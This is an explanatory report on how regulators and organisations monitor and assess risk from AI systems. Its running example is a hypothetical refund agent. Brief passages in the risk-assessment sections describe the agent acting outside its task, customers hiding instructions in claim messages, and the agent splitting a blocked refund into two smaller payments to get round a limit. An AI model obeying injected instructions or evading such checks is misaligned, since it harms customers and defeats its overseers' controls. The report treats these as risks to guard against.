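The UK's FCA published its own examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. It drew them from a wide range of sources rather than from an inspection of a defined group of firms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes 20 brief case studies and lists the sources as supervisory work, an online survey, conversations with companies, consumer bodies and academics, and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms try out systems with the regulator's help. Firms apply to join the Lab, so those the FCA sees there are probably more willing than most to show a regulator their work.

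*FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the FCA found failings at more than 200 companies. Even if that total is right, it does not show how common any one failing is.

The FCA described firms that launched AI tools before setting up governance, National Law Review reports. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge a decision, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. At the retailer, a clerk might notice in the agent's second week that it was refusing valid claims. If nobody is responsible for the agent, she may write to the IT department, which checks the servers and finds nothing wrong with them.

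Some firms also failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. A retailer might, for example, start with an agent that only recommends refunds, and monitor it by counting how often staff reject its recommendations. If the retailer later lets the agent pay small refunds without staff approval, there are no rejections to count in those cases, so the rejection rate falls just as the agent's errors start to reach customers.

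Like APRA, the FCA found firms that accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm had built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the model was retired. Some firms assumed that customers would understand what their AI produced. Another firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Small tests like this give a firm evidence about its customers that it could not get from the model's logs.

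The FCA was also concerned that firms can rely too much on manual checks and feel safe while the fault in the model remains, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that such firms should consider changing the model or how they use it. Suppose the retailer's staff correct the same date error 20 times a month in refunds above £200. The review corrects those 20 refunds, but the agent is making the same error in smaller refunds that nobody reviews.

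Legal 500 reports that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents and will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports could show the regulator failures across the industry that it cannot see by visiting a few firms. But firms can report only the near-misses they detect, and a firm that keeps no traces will detect few, so in the first years the firms that report the most may well be those with the best monitoring.

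### Whether AI needs its own rules

The FCA and APRA appear to disagree about how far AI is a special case. The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI because it believes existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks. It tells firms not to treat AI governance as a separate compliance exercise. APRA, however, found gaps in the monitoring, change management and retirement of AI systems, and attributed them to firms treating AI risk as "just another technology".

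There is a good argument for the FCA's position. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its rules on senior managers make named individuals accountable for their part of the business. Both apply whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent made the decision, so a firm cannot avoid them by arguing that its software is not AI. They also do not go out of date with each new kind of model. The American guidance shows the difficulty with rules that depend on defining a model. It leaves out the newest systems because they were changing too fast.

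Most of the apparent conflict between the FCA and APRA arises because the FCA's claim is about the law, while APRA's complaint is about how firms apply its standards. APRA does not dispute the FCA's claim. It describes its own standards as neutral between technologies, and said when it released the letter that it was "not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage". The FCA largely agrees with APRA's complaint, and wants firms to adapt their risk frameworks to AI where necessary and to monitor the results continuously. A bank supervised by both could satisfy them with one set of controls.

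APRA is firmer than the FCA. It lists minimum expectations, including an inventory of AI tools and uses, and says it will pursue enforcement where appropriate against firms that fail to control the risks. The FCA's examples create no new requirements. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, note that APRA wrote in technology-neutral language but that "the substance is anything but". That seems a fair reading, since the inventory expectation applies only to AI. APRA has in effect set out much of an AI framework without making new rules.

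Ropes & Gray report that the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury in January 2026. The committee also recommended publishing examples of good and poor practice. Critics of the FCA's approach can cite evidence from APRA, which found that most firms accepted that APRA's general standards covered AI, but few had put governance into practice. This suggests that a general duty alone does not lead firms to monitor their AI. It does not show that a more specific law would work better, but there is some evidence from the United States on both kinds of law.

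A regulator can use general law against a firm that fails to test its AI. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, under consumer protection and fair lending laws. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending model for unequal effects on different groups. One input was the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college, so two applicants with the same income and repayment record could get different scores because of where they had studied. If Black and Hispanic applicants more often attended colleges with high default rates, the model would put them at a disadvantage without using their race.

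Earnest agreed to set up governance and testing for its models. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The settlement also came after the lending decisions. A rejected applicant could hardly have discovered the problem alone, because she would see her own refusal but not the pattern across thousands of applications or the lack of testing.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

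New York City has a law written specifically for AI, Local Law 144. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first in the world to require independent audits of algorithms for bias. N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144* that an employer using an automated tool to assess candidates must have it audited every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

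Because the law requires publication, outsiders can look for signs of compliance without asking employers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

This does not show that the other 95% broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company that ranks applications with software and then has recruiters look at each one might conclude that it needs no audit. Its website would look the same as that of a company that uses no AI or one that ignores the law. The researchers called this null compliance, because a missing report cannot be classed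 as either obedience or a breach.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody has ruled on those 17, but the counts differ so much that a clean inspection result may depend as much on the inspector as on the firm.

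DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate. According to the Comptroller's summary on 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department also made limited efforts to look for breaches itself and handled complaints inconsistently. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant who never received a notice does not know that software rejected her and so has no reason to complain.

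The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the law may work better with stronger enforcement. Its record so far suggests that an AI-specific duty achieves little if the authority cannot find out who uses AI.

### What examiners can see, and where they look

Examiners can check what firms mean by their survey answers. The UK survey left it unclear whether firms that reported ongoing monitoring were checking their AI's decisions. APRA looked at this more directly and found that few firms could detect drift or bias in good time. The two results come from different countries, but they are consistent if much of what firms call monitoring does not test whether decisions are right. Examiners can also find weaknesses that a firm is unaware of. For example, a director who relies on a vendor's slides would probably report in a survey, in good faith, that her board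 oversees AI.

But examiners have looked at few places, mostly in finance. APRA examined large firms, and smaller ones may have weaker monitoring but also fewer AI-driven decisions to monitor. In government, BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that the Comptroller's 2025 audit of four state agencies found no inventory of AI and limited training. These agencies used AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners and detecting licence fraud. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a later state audit found New York City's government relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting or more AI, and it does not show how many tools the agencies left out.

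Only 24% of financial authorities collect data on how their industry is adopting AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's 2026 research on AI in financial services. The others would have to find out which firms depend most on AI before they could inspect them.

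## Why monitoring is missing, according to the people who do it

Regulators' inspections show that many firms seldom check what their AI decides, but show less about why. The engineers, data scientists and compliance staff who would do the checking have given their reasons in workshops, focus groups, interviews and questionnaires. Many wanted to monitor something but had trouble doing so, for example because another team held the records or nobody had defined what counted as an error.

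### Who gave the explanations

The broadest source is the NIST study, for which Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. They heard from about 200 outside experts and from staff of more than ten federal agencies. They took notes instead of recording, then sorted the remarks, together with excerpts from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operational, human factors (how people understand and use the system), security, compliance and large-scale impacts (effects on society). Five problems came up whatever people were trying to monitor:

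- methods: there are no trusted standards for what to measure or which tools to use,
- visibility: organisations cannot see inside the models they use, and share little information with each other,
- pace of change: products change and spread to new users faster than people can adapt the checks,
- incentives: competition rewards a quick launch, and companies gain little by reporting incidents,
- resources: monitoring takes money, computing power and qualified staff.

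In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of what teams record. They ran seven focus groups with 37 people, nearly all data scientists or engineers, at banks and at financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce companies. Participants described real incidents, including how each fault came to light and how they traced it. The models they discussed make predictions that staff or other software act on, so the results may not fully apply to agents.

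| What teams record | Focus groups, out of seven |
|---|---|
| The model's predictions, such as the share of "yes" answers | 6 |
| The inputs the model receives, such as how many values are missing | 5 |
| The actions that follow from the predictions | 4 |
| The outcomes of those actions | 4 |
| Which version of the decision rules was in force | 1 |

Participants in four groups wanted more data on outcomes but could not get it. Results arrived late, or the product had no place for customers to comment. Sometimes the system's own action hides the outcome. If a fraud model blocks a payment, for example, nobody learns whether the payment was legitimate. One team solved this by making predictions for a small part of its traffic without acting on them, to see what happened. Others could not do this because of regulation or the risk to the business.

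*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a written survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, more than three quarters of them in Pakistan, Australia and the United States. Seventy-seven percent of respondents said they monitored systems in use. About 31 people described the difficulties of monitoring. Of their answers, 40% concerned extra work and cost, 31% setting up monitors, 21% connecting monitors to existing software, and only 8% poor or missing data, including ground truth.

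That order does not show which obstacle matters most. Missing outcome data was a small problem in the questionnaire but a problem for four of the seven focus groups. The researchers also asked only people who monitored systems about difficulties, so the 23% who did not monitor them, and who may know best why monitoring is missing, had no chance to explain.

These studies are good evidence of how an obstacle works, but poor evidence of how common it is. None of them measured how much each obstacle reduces monitoring. The participants were volunteers, so they probably cared more about monitoring than most of their colleagues. Leest and colleagues did not compare what participants said with their dashboards or incident records. At the largest NIST workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors, though they could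 choose several roles.

### Nobody has agreed what counts as wrong

Somebody has to choose the threshold for an alert. If an AI agent that handles refunds starts refusing 19% of claims instead of 12%, the finance manager may welcome the rise as a sign that it is catching false claims, while the customer service manager thinks it is turning honest people away. If they can't agree, the engineer has to pick a number herself or leave the alert switched off.

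Practitioners describe similar disagreements. In two of the focus groups, data scientists accepted a model if its predictions matched the real frequency, for example if it flagged 10% of cases when 10% were positive. Business staff wanted the model to trigger the number of actions they had planned for. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 19 people who work on products that use language models, describes user tests in which technical staff called an odd response a bug but the user was delighted with it.

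More data does not always settle whether a system is fair, because auditors can reach opposite verdicts from the same data if nobody has specified what fairness means. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, because its rate of false positives (people it wrongly rated as high-risk) differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given rating corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group.

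Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second reoffend. A tool rates 75 of the first group and 25 of the second as high-risk. In both groups, 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people reoffend, so the tool is calibrated. But among the people who don't reoffend, it rated 30 out of 50 in the first group as high-risk (60%) and only 10 out of 70 in the second (14%). A monitor that compares false positives would raise an alert every month, even though one that checks calibration would raise none.

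Without a written definition, organisations depend on someone noticing that something looks odd. In five of the seven focus groups, people judged correctness largely by unwritten knowledge. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. This works for glaring errors. If the refund agent refused everybody, a colleague would hear about it within hours, but she might never notice if it refused seven more claims in every hundred than it should.

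### An alert that belongs to nobody

Suppose the two managers settle on a threshold of 15%, and the alert goes to the team that runs the agent. The team finds that neither the model nor its instructions have changed, and closes the alert. The cause is the new courier's dates, but the logistics department, which hired the courier, does not receive alerts about refunds.

Leest and colleagues heard several accounts of divided ownership. One team owns the source data, another the model, and a third the rules that turn predictions into actions. In four of the seven groups, participants said that missing measurements at the boundaries between teams made it hard to tell a serious fault from a harmless change. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked what the plan was when a monitor found an anomaly, and "who can act on it?"

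The problem may be worse for agents, because more departments have a stake in them. In TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice*, Michael Privat, chief data and engineering officer at the healthcare administration company Availity, says that "if everyone owns the thing, no one owns the thing". In most organisations he talks to, engineering, legal, compliance and production share responsibility for governing agents.

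Appointing one person does not solve this if she cannot require colleagues to help. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a start-up where one governance officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements into technical language. After a workshop on sharing the work, seven of eight participants agreed that governance competed with product improvements for limited time and resources.

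Even a team with time and authority may not know what to repair. van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had collected evidence of failures but could not tell whether the fault lay in the instructions to the model, the software that fetches documents for it, or the model itself. If alerts rarely lead to a repair and many are false, people stop reading them. One of the focus-group teams cut its false alarms by treating a change as important only when signals coincided, such as more missing values in an input and a shift in the predictions.

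### A vendor that withholds details or changes the model

The retailer can measure what its agent does without knowing how the model works, but it needs to know when the model changes. Suppose the vendor replaces the model on 1 June and refusals rise that month. The spring baseline describes only the old model. If the retailer knows the date of the change, it can give both models the same 200 past claims and compare the answers, provided the vendor still offers the old model. If it doesn't know the date, its staff may spend weeks looking for a change in the customers or the couriers.

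Model changes cause trouble even for teams that know about them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 case studies and a survey of practitioners about 86 agents in use or on trial. Seventeen of the 20 case studies relied on closed models, whose developers don't disclose their inner workings. Teams had written their instructions and tests around how one model behaved, so a newer model could break the agent's workflow. Some teams kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. Attendees at the NIST workshops also struggled to check the AI features that vendors kept adding to products their organisations already used.

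Vendors have reasons to withhold details, including trade secrets and the risk of being sued over their training data, so customers often have to trust what they cannot check. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of people in industry, participants felt that even a site visit would not let them fully trust a supplier's governance.

One NIST attendee pointed out that vendors have little reason to build better monitoring into their products unless customers will pay for it. A retailer that has never seen a detailed trace may not know to ask for one.

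### Records in separate places

An organisation can have all the records it needs to find a fault and still not find it. One focus-group team had "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that brought in its source data. The team said it recorded every version of its settings but had no automatic way to compare the changes with shifts in the model's behaviour. Of the seven groups, Leest and colleagues rated only this one as advanced in monitoring.

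For the refund agent, the vendor's log might identify each run by a run number, the retailer's database by an order number, and the courier's records by a parcel number. Anyone judging a refusal needs all three records. If the agent writes the order and parcel numbers into every trace, software can join the records in seconds. If it doesn't, somebody has to match them by time, and two claims that arrive in the same minute are easy to confuse. Adding the numbers takes very little work before launch. After launch, the retailer may have to ask the vendor to change its product, and the old traces will still lack them.

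Diagrams of how data moves between systems also help, but only two of the seven groups kept them. One of the two noticed that it was using fewer samples than before, and could see from the diagram which filter was removing them. Another group took a few months to notice that a filter had excluded a quarter of its data.

### Private accounts and private data

When an employee uses a chatbot on her own account, only she and the chatbot company have a record of the conversation. Her employer's network log may show that she visited the site from a work computer, but not what she asked, and it shows nothing if she used her phone. Monitoring approved tools more closely could make this worse, since an employee who knows that her manager can read her questions has a reason to ask the awkward ones elsewhere.

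Organisations are not always free to read the records they hold, because the records may contain personal or confidential information. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. Customers may also disclose personal details, as when someone asking for a refund gives her address or explains that she claimed late because she was in hospital. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists the lawful collection and storage of such records among the difficulties of monitoring.

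If the retailer deleted all names and customer numbers from the traces, it could not detect that the agent had opened another customer's file. A better method is to replace each customer number with a code that is always the same for that customer. Software can then see that customer A made the claim and that the agent opened customer B's file, without staff learning who A and B are. The codes do not help staff judge whether the agent should have made an exception for the customer in hospital, because somebody has to read her message. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's actions can identify people even after names are removed.

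### A cost today against a loss that may never come

Suppose one of the retailer's staff checks 400 refund decisions a month. At six minutes each, this takes 40 hours and costs £1,000 at £25 an hour. One decision in a hundred is wrong, so she finds about four errors. If an error costs £40 on average, correcting them saves £160, and the check looks like a waste of money.

The check pays for itself only if the errors have a common cause. If two of the four come from the same date fault, that fault may cause about half of the 100 errors the agent makes each month, and fixing it would save about £2,000 a month. Two cases are weak evidence, but they would justify a closer look. The manager who sets the budget would have to spend the £1,000 without knowing whether the check will find such a fault.

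An organisation also has less reason to monitor for errors when someone else bears the loss. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer keeps the customer's £40. If most of the errors are wrong refusals, the retailer could end up paying for better monitoring and then for more refunds. Attendees at the NIST workshops complained that developers and deployers had too little incentive to worry about harm to other people. Laws can create an incentive, but the EU's postponed monitoring duties would not cover refunds.

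Organisations that do not monitor also have less evidence that they should. In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, about three quarters of the people who monitored their systems had encountered problems in use, compared with fewer than half of those who did not. Some people may have started monitoring because of a problem, which would produce the same pattern. But some of those who reported no problems had probably missed them, and a manager who has seen none will find it hard to ask for £1,000 a month for monitoring.

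### When light monitoring is reasonable

Some organisations may monitor lightly because little can go wrong. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake". There is good evidence that many teams keep the stakes low on purpose. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of agents mainly served the company's own employees, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Practitioners said they introduced agents internally first because mistakes there do less harm and experts are close by.

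One case study covers an agent that investigates faults in software services. It writes reports for engineers and cannot change the live system. An engineer who receives a wrong report loses some time, but she can examine the system herself and see the mistake. She is in effect monitoring the agent, so an elaborate set of alerts would add little.

This arrangement works because the engineer sees every report, can check it against something other than the agent's own account, and can ignore it without harm. Other systems that only advise may lack these safeguards. A recruiter who receives a ranked list of 500 applicants and reads the top 20 makes the final choice herself, but she never sees the applicants the software wrongly ranked too low. The employee who approves a £220 refund does see the case, but if she relies on the same wrong delivery date as the agent, she will make the same mistake.

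Stakes that start low can also rise without anyone reconsidering the monitoring. For example, the refund agent may move from recommending refunds to paying them, and staff no longer correct its mistakes. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, customers outside the company were already the main users of 40% of the agents. In one of their case studies, an agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, and its developers learn of mistakes late, through financial losses or delays for patients.

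The teams that Pan and colleagues studied are probably more careful than most, since they were using or trialling an agent and agreed to discuss it with researchers. In the surveys of managers, around half or more of organisations let some AI act within set rules without routine review.

Low stakes cannot explain the lack of monitoring in some organisations, because it is also weak where mistakes can do serious harm. Two of the three focus groups at banks, both from the same bank, reported early-stage monitoring, which Leest and colleagues define as mostly manual, with basic tracking that teams rarely act on. The large Australian firms that could seldom detect drift in good time were also trying or introducing AI in work such as loan applications.

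## How the risk of an autonomous decision is assessed

Whether an organisation can reasonably monitor an agent lightly depends on how much harm the agent could do, which a risk assessment estimates. The law requires some deployers to carry out an assessment for certain uses, but the steps are much the same for any system.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The review mostly concerns companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These companies worry about risks such as models helping people build chemical weapons, so only some of the findings apply to a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The five stages come from general standards and apply to both developers and retailers.

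### Assessing the refund agent

The assessor first records the agent's purpose and owner. In this case, the agent pays or refuses refunds under the returns policy, and it must not take on related tasks, such as offering discounts to calm angry customers. She also considers how customers might misuse it, for example by inventing a story or hiding instructions to the agent in a message. Most organisations do not systematically list such misuses, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The owner should be one named person with the authority to switch the agent off.

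Next she lists the agent's permissions, which may be wider than its task requires. The agent needs to read one claimant's order, but its account can open every customer's file. The retailer also needs a cap on total payments, because an agent that wrongly paid £200 on each of 10,000 claims in a month would pay out £2 million without exceeding the £200 limit on any claim.

The people affected include customers who make claims, strangers whose files the agent might open, and staff who handle the complaints. If the agent often misreads messages from people who write poor English, they will receive most of the wrong refusals. Ziosi and colleagues note that harms such as discrimination are hard to quantify, so the assessor should record who bears each harm as well as adding up the financial losses.

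She can borrow two methods from nuclear engineering to find ways the agent could fail. A fault tree works back from a harm to its causes. For "an honest customer gets no refund", she finds a misread message, an outdated copy of the policy and a wrong delivery date. An event tree works forward from an event to its consequences. For "we hire a new courier", she finds wrong delivery dates, then wrong refusals, then so many complaints that staff start approving appeals without reading them and pay refunds that aren't owed. She might have missed those payments if she had looked only for causes of wrong refusals.

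She then estimates the likelihood and severity of each failure. Suppose she expects the agent to decide 1% of claims wrongly, at £50 each. With 10,000 decisions a month, that costs £5,000 a month. She also estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance per decision that the agent leaks the customer database to an outsider, which would cost £2 million. The expected cost of the leak is £200,000 a month (10,000 × 1/100,000 × £2 million). This is an average over many months, and no leak would happen in about nine out of ten of them.

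Next, she chooses controls. A product-safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues describe ranks safe design first, then guards, then instructions to the user, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For the leak, a safe design would give the agent access only to the claimant's file. A guard would be software that checks each request and blocks suspicious ones. The weakest control would be an instruction telling the agent not to open other files, since a model may not follow it.

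After choosing the controls, she estimates the remaining risk. If restricted access cuts the chance of a leak to 1 in 10 million, the expected cost falls to £2,000 a month. The owner then accepts that risk in writing or asks for more controls. She should also look at the total, because twenty individually small risks may add up to more than she would accept. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to assess risks individually in their safety frameworks and often leave out how to combine them.

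Finally, the assessor lists the events that require a new assessment, because a yearly review would come too late for most of them. These include a new model, tool or permission, a higher payment limit, a new courier, a large rise in claims, and any serious incident.

### What a likelihood-by-severity grid hides

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity as low, medium or high and read the overall rating from a grid called a risk matrix, instead of calculating expected costs. Suppose the retailer rates a monthly chance of failure below 10% as low and above 50% as high, and a cost below £1,000 as low and above £100,000 as high. A failure rated high on one scale and low on the other is medium overall, as is one rated medium on both. A failure rated high on one scale and medium on the other is high overall.

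| Failure | Chance in a month | Cost each time | Grid rating | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund decisions | Almost certain | £50 | Medium | £5,000 |
| Leak of the customer database | 9.5% | £2 million | Medium | £200,000 |
| Agent stops working for a day | 55% | £1,500 | High | £825 |
| Agent pays a batch of refunds twice | 45% | £90,000 | Medium | £40,500 |

The leak gets the same rating as the wrong refunds, although its expected cost is forty times as high. The day's stoppage gets the highest rating but has the lowest expected cost.

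Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical risk matrices can give identical ratings to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a matrix ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

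Grids do worst when frequent failures do little damage and rare ones do a lot. Cox called them "worse than useless" in such cases, because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. For example, a retailer that used the grid to choose between the last two rows of the table would wrongly fix the stoppage before the double payments, whereas a coin toss would give it an even chance of choosing correctly. Failures of AI agents probably often follow this pattern, with many small mistakes and an occasional very damaging one.

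The rating also depends on the period over which assessors judge likelihood. A leak with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per decision sounds negligible, but at 10,000 decisions a month, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5% over a month and about 70% over a year. Two assessors who agree on every fact could therefore rate the leak's likelihood differently, one as low and the other as high. A grid also leaves out the price of each remedy, so a retailer cannot use the ratings alone to decide where to spend its money.

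Defenders of grids reply that the discussion matters more than the rating. A grid keeps a workshop on track, gives people from legal, IT and customer service a common vocabulary, and produces a picture a board can take in quickly. The retailer's logistics manager might mention the new courier's dates only because somebody asked her how likely a wrong refusal was. This justifies holding the workshop, but not using the colour of a square to decide which failure to fix first.

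The numbers in an expected-cost calculation are guesses too, which is a stronger objection. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Nobody at the retailer knows that the chance of a leak is 1 in 100,000, but the assessor can give a range. If the chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is between £20,000 and £2 million a month. Even the lowest figure is four times the cost of the wrong refunds, so the assessor can tell that the leak should come first, which two squares marked "medium" could not show.

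### What a clean test can establish

Testing an agent before launch gives a better estimate of its failure rate than guessing. Suppose the retailer runs the agent on 300 past claims and it never opens the wrong customer's file. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the agent would have a 99% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely.

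Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small medical trials. For 300 tests, this limit is 0.99%, and a single failure would raise it to about 1.6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that specialists in drug safety use the rule when a feared side effect did not occur in a trial.

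Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. The retailer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the agent opens the wrong file in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, which is as many tests as it receives claims in three months. To bring its highest plausible estimate of the cost of leaks down to £5,000 a month, the cost of wrong refunds, it would need 12 million such tests, equal to a hundred years of claims. Testing alone is therefore impractical for leaks, and restricting the agent's access takes far less time.

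Tests of ordinary performance can be inconclusive too. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after a change, gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, a success rate as low as 78.9% was still plausible, so the verdict was neither pass nor fail. An inconclusive verdict may frustrate a manager who wants a yes or no, but it is better than a pass the evidence doesn't support.

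The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and that they represent the cases the agent will meet. Real tests often violate both assumptions. If one employee writes all 300 messages, they probably share her spelling and her idea of a normal claim. If the 300 claims come from 30 orders, with ten slightly different messages per order, they may provide little more information than 30 tests. Claims from the spring involve few Christmas presents, where the person asking for a refund is often not the buyer. Some customers will also look for weaknesses, and a trick that works in one message out of 10,000 becomes common once somebody posts it online.

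A test counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when they read that none occurred. Testers who check only the payment could mistake a run in which the system acted outside its task for a clean one.

Testing can also miss rare behaviour because it covers far fewer cases than real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. The refund agent works on a far smaller scale, but it goes outside its task in only one in 1,000 runs, so there is a 74% chance that 300 tests would include no such run.

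All these calculations concern failures the testers already have in mind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for failures nobody has thought of. After each test, the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure not seen before. The limit remains valid even if the testers check it after every run and stop as soon as they like the result, which would bias many simpler methods.

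The method was tested on records of coding agents at work, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. It needed about 3,045 sessions on average to establish, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. By the rule of three, 30 clean tests would establish the same limit for a single known failure. The method needed about a hundred times as many because new kinds of failure kept appearing. The true chance of a new kind started at around 15% and fell slowly.

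Checking so many sessions reliably is expensive. When Li and colleagues used a cheaper, less accurate labeller for most of the work and checked a sample of its labels, the number of reliable checks fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. A retailer with many past claims and few expert staff might prefer this trade-off.

No amount of sampling solves the problem of very harmful failures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a failure too rare to appear in any test can still do more damage than all the failures the tests found. Testers should therefore treat a test that finds no failures as evidence only about common failures, and guard against rare disasters by restricting what the agent is permitted to do.

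### What autonomy adds

An agent that acts alone changes the risks of refunds in several ways. A retailer may miss this if it assumes that it already knows the risks from years of managing clerks, who also make mistakes.

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a task. If the refund agent gets each of its four steps right 99.75% of the time, it decides about 1% of claims wrongly. If the retailer extends the task to 20 steps of the same quality, about 5% of runs will contain an error. These figures assume that errors are independent and never corrected. In practice, an agent may notice a mistake and recover, which lowers the error rate. It may also pick the wrong order early on and complete the remaining steps correctly, but for the wrong customer.

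Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send emails can email one customer's address to another. An agent that can only read the records has no obvious way to leak them, and one that can only send emails has nothing to leak. The assessor therefore has to consider combinations of permissions, and their number grows quickly, from six pairs with four permissions to 45 with ten.

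One fault can also affect thousands of cases before anyone notices. A single agent applies the same error to every claim, whereas twenty clerks who misread the returns policy will probably misread it in different ways and may correct one another. Suppose the retailer extends its 30-day limit to 60 days for Christmas, but the agent still uses the old policy. If a fifth of the month's 10,000 claims fall between the two limits, the agent will wrongly refuse 2,000 people. At £50 each, this comes to £100,000. An assessor who based the severity rating on the £50 from a single wrong refusal would greatly underestimate the risk.

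Agents can also affect each other. The retailer might have a second agent that looks for fraud and treats a refused refund as a warning sign. If the refund agent is stricter with customers who have a fraud warning, one wrong refusal leads to a warning, which leads to another refusal. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues leave groups of interacting agents to future research. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested agents in a shared workspace and found that tests starting from a clean workspace wrongly predicted what happened in live runs. A retailer that tests its refund agent on an empty database could make the same mistake.

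The agent can also change after the assessment. Zhao and colleagues studied how much an organisation can learn from an agent's old traces before changing the agent. Suppose the retailer lowers the refund limit from £200 to £100. For claims up to £100, the agent should act as before, so the old traces are enough. A claim for £180 now goes to a member of staff, and the retailer has to estimate how that person will decide it. But if the agent can try again after the system blocks a payment, it might split the £180 into two refunds of £90. The old traces can't show whether it would, because the system had never blocked a payment of that size.

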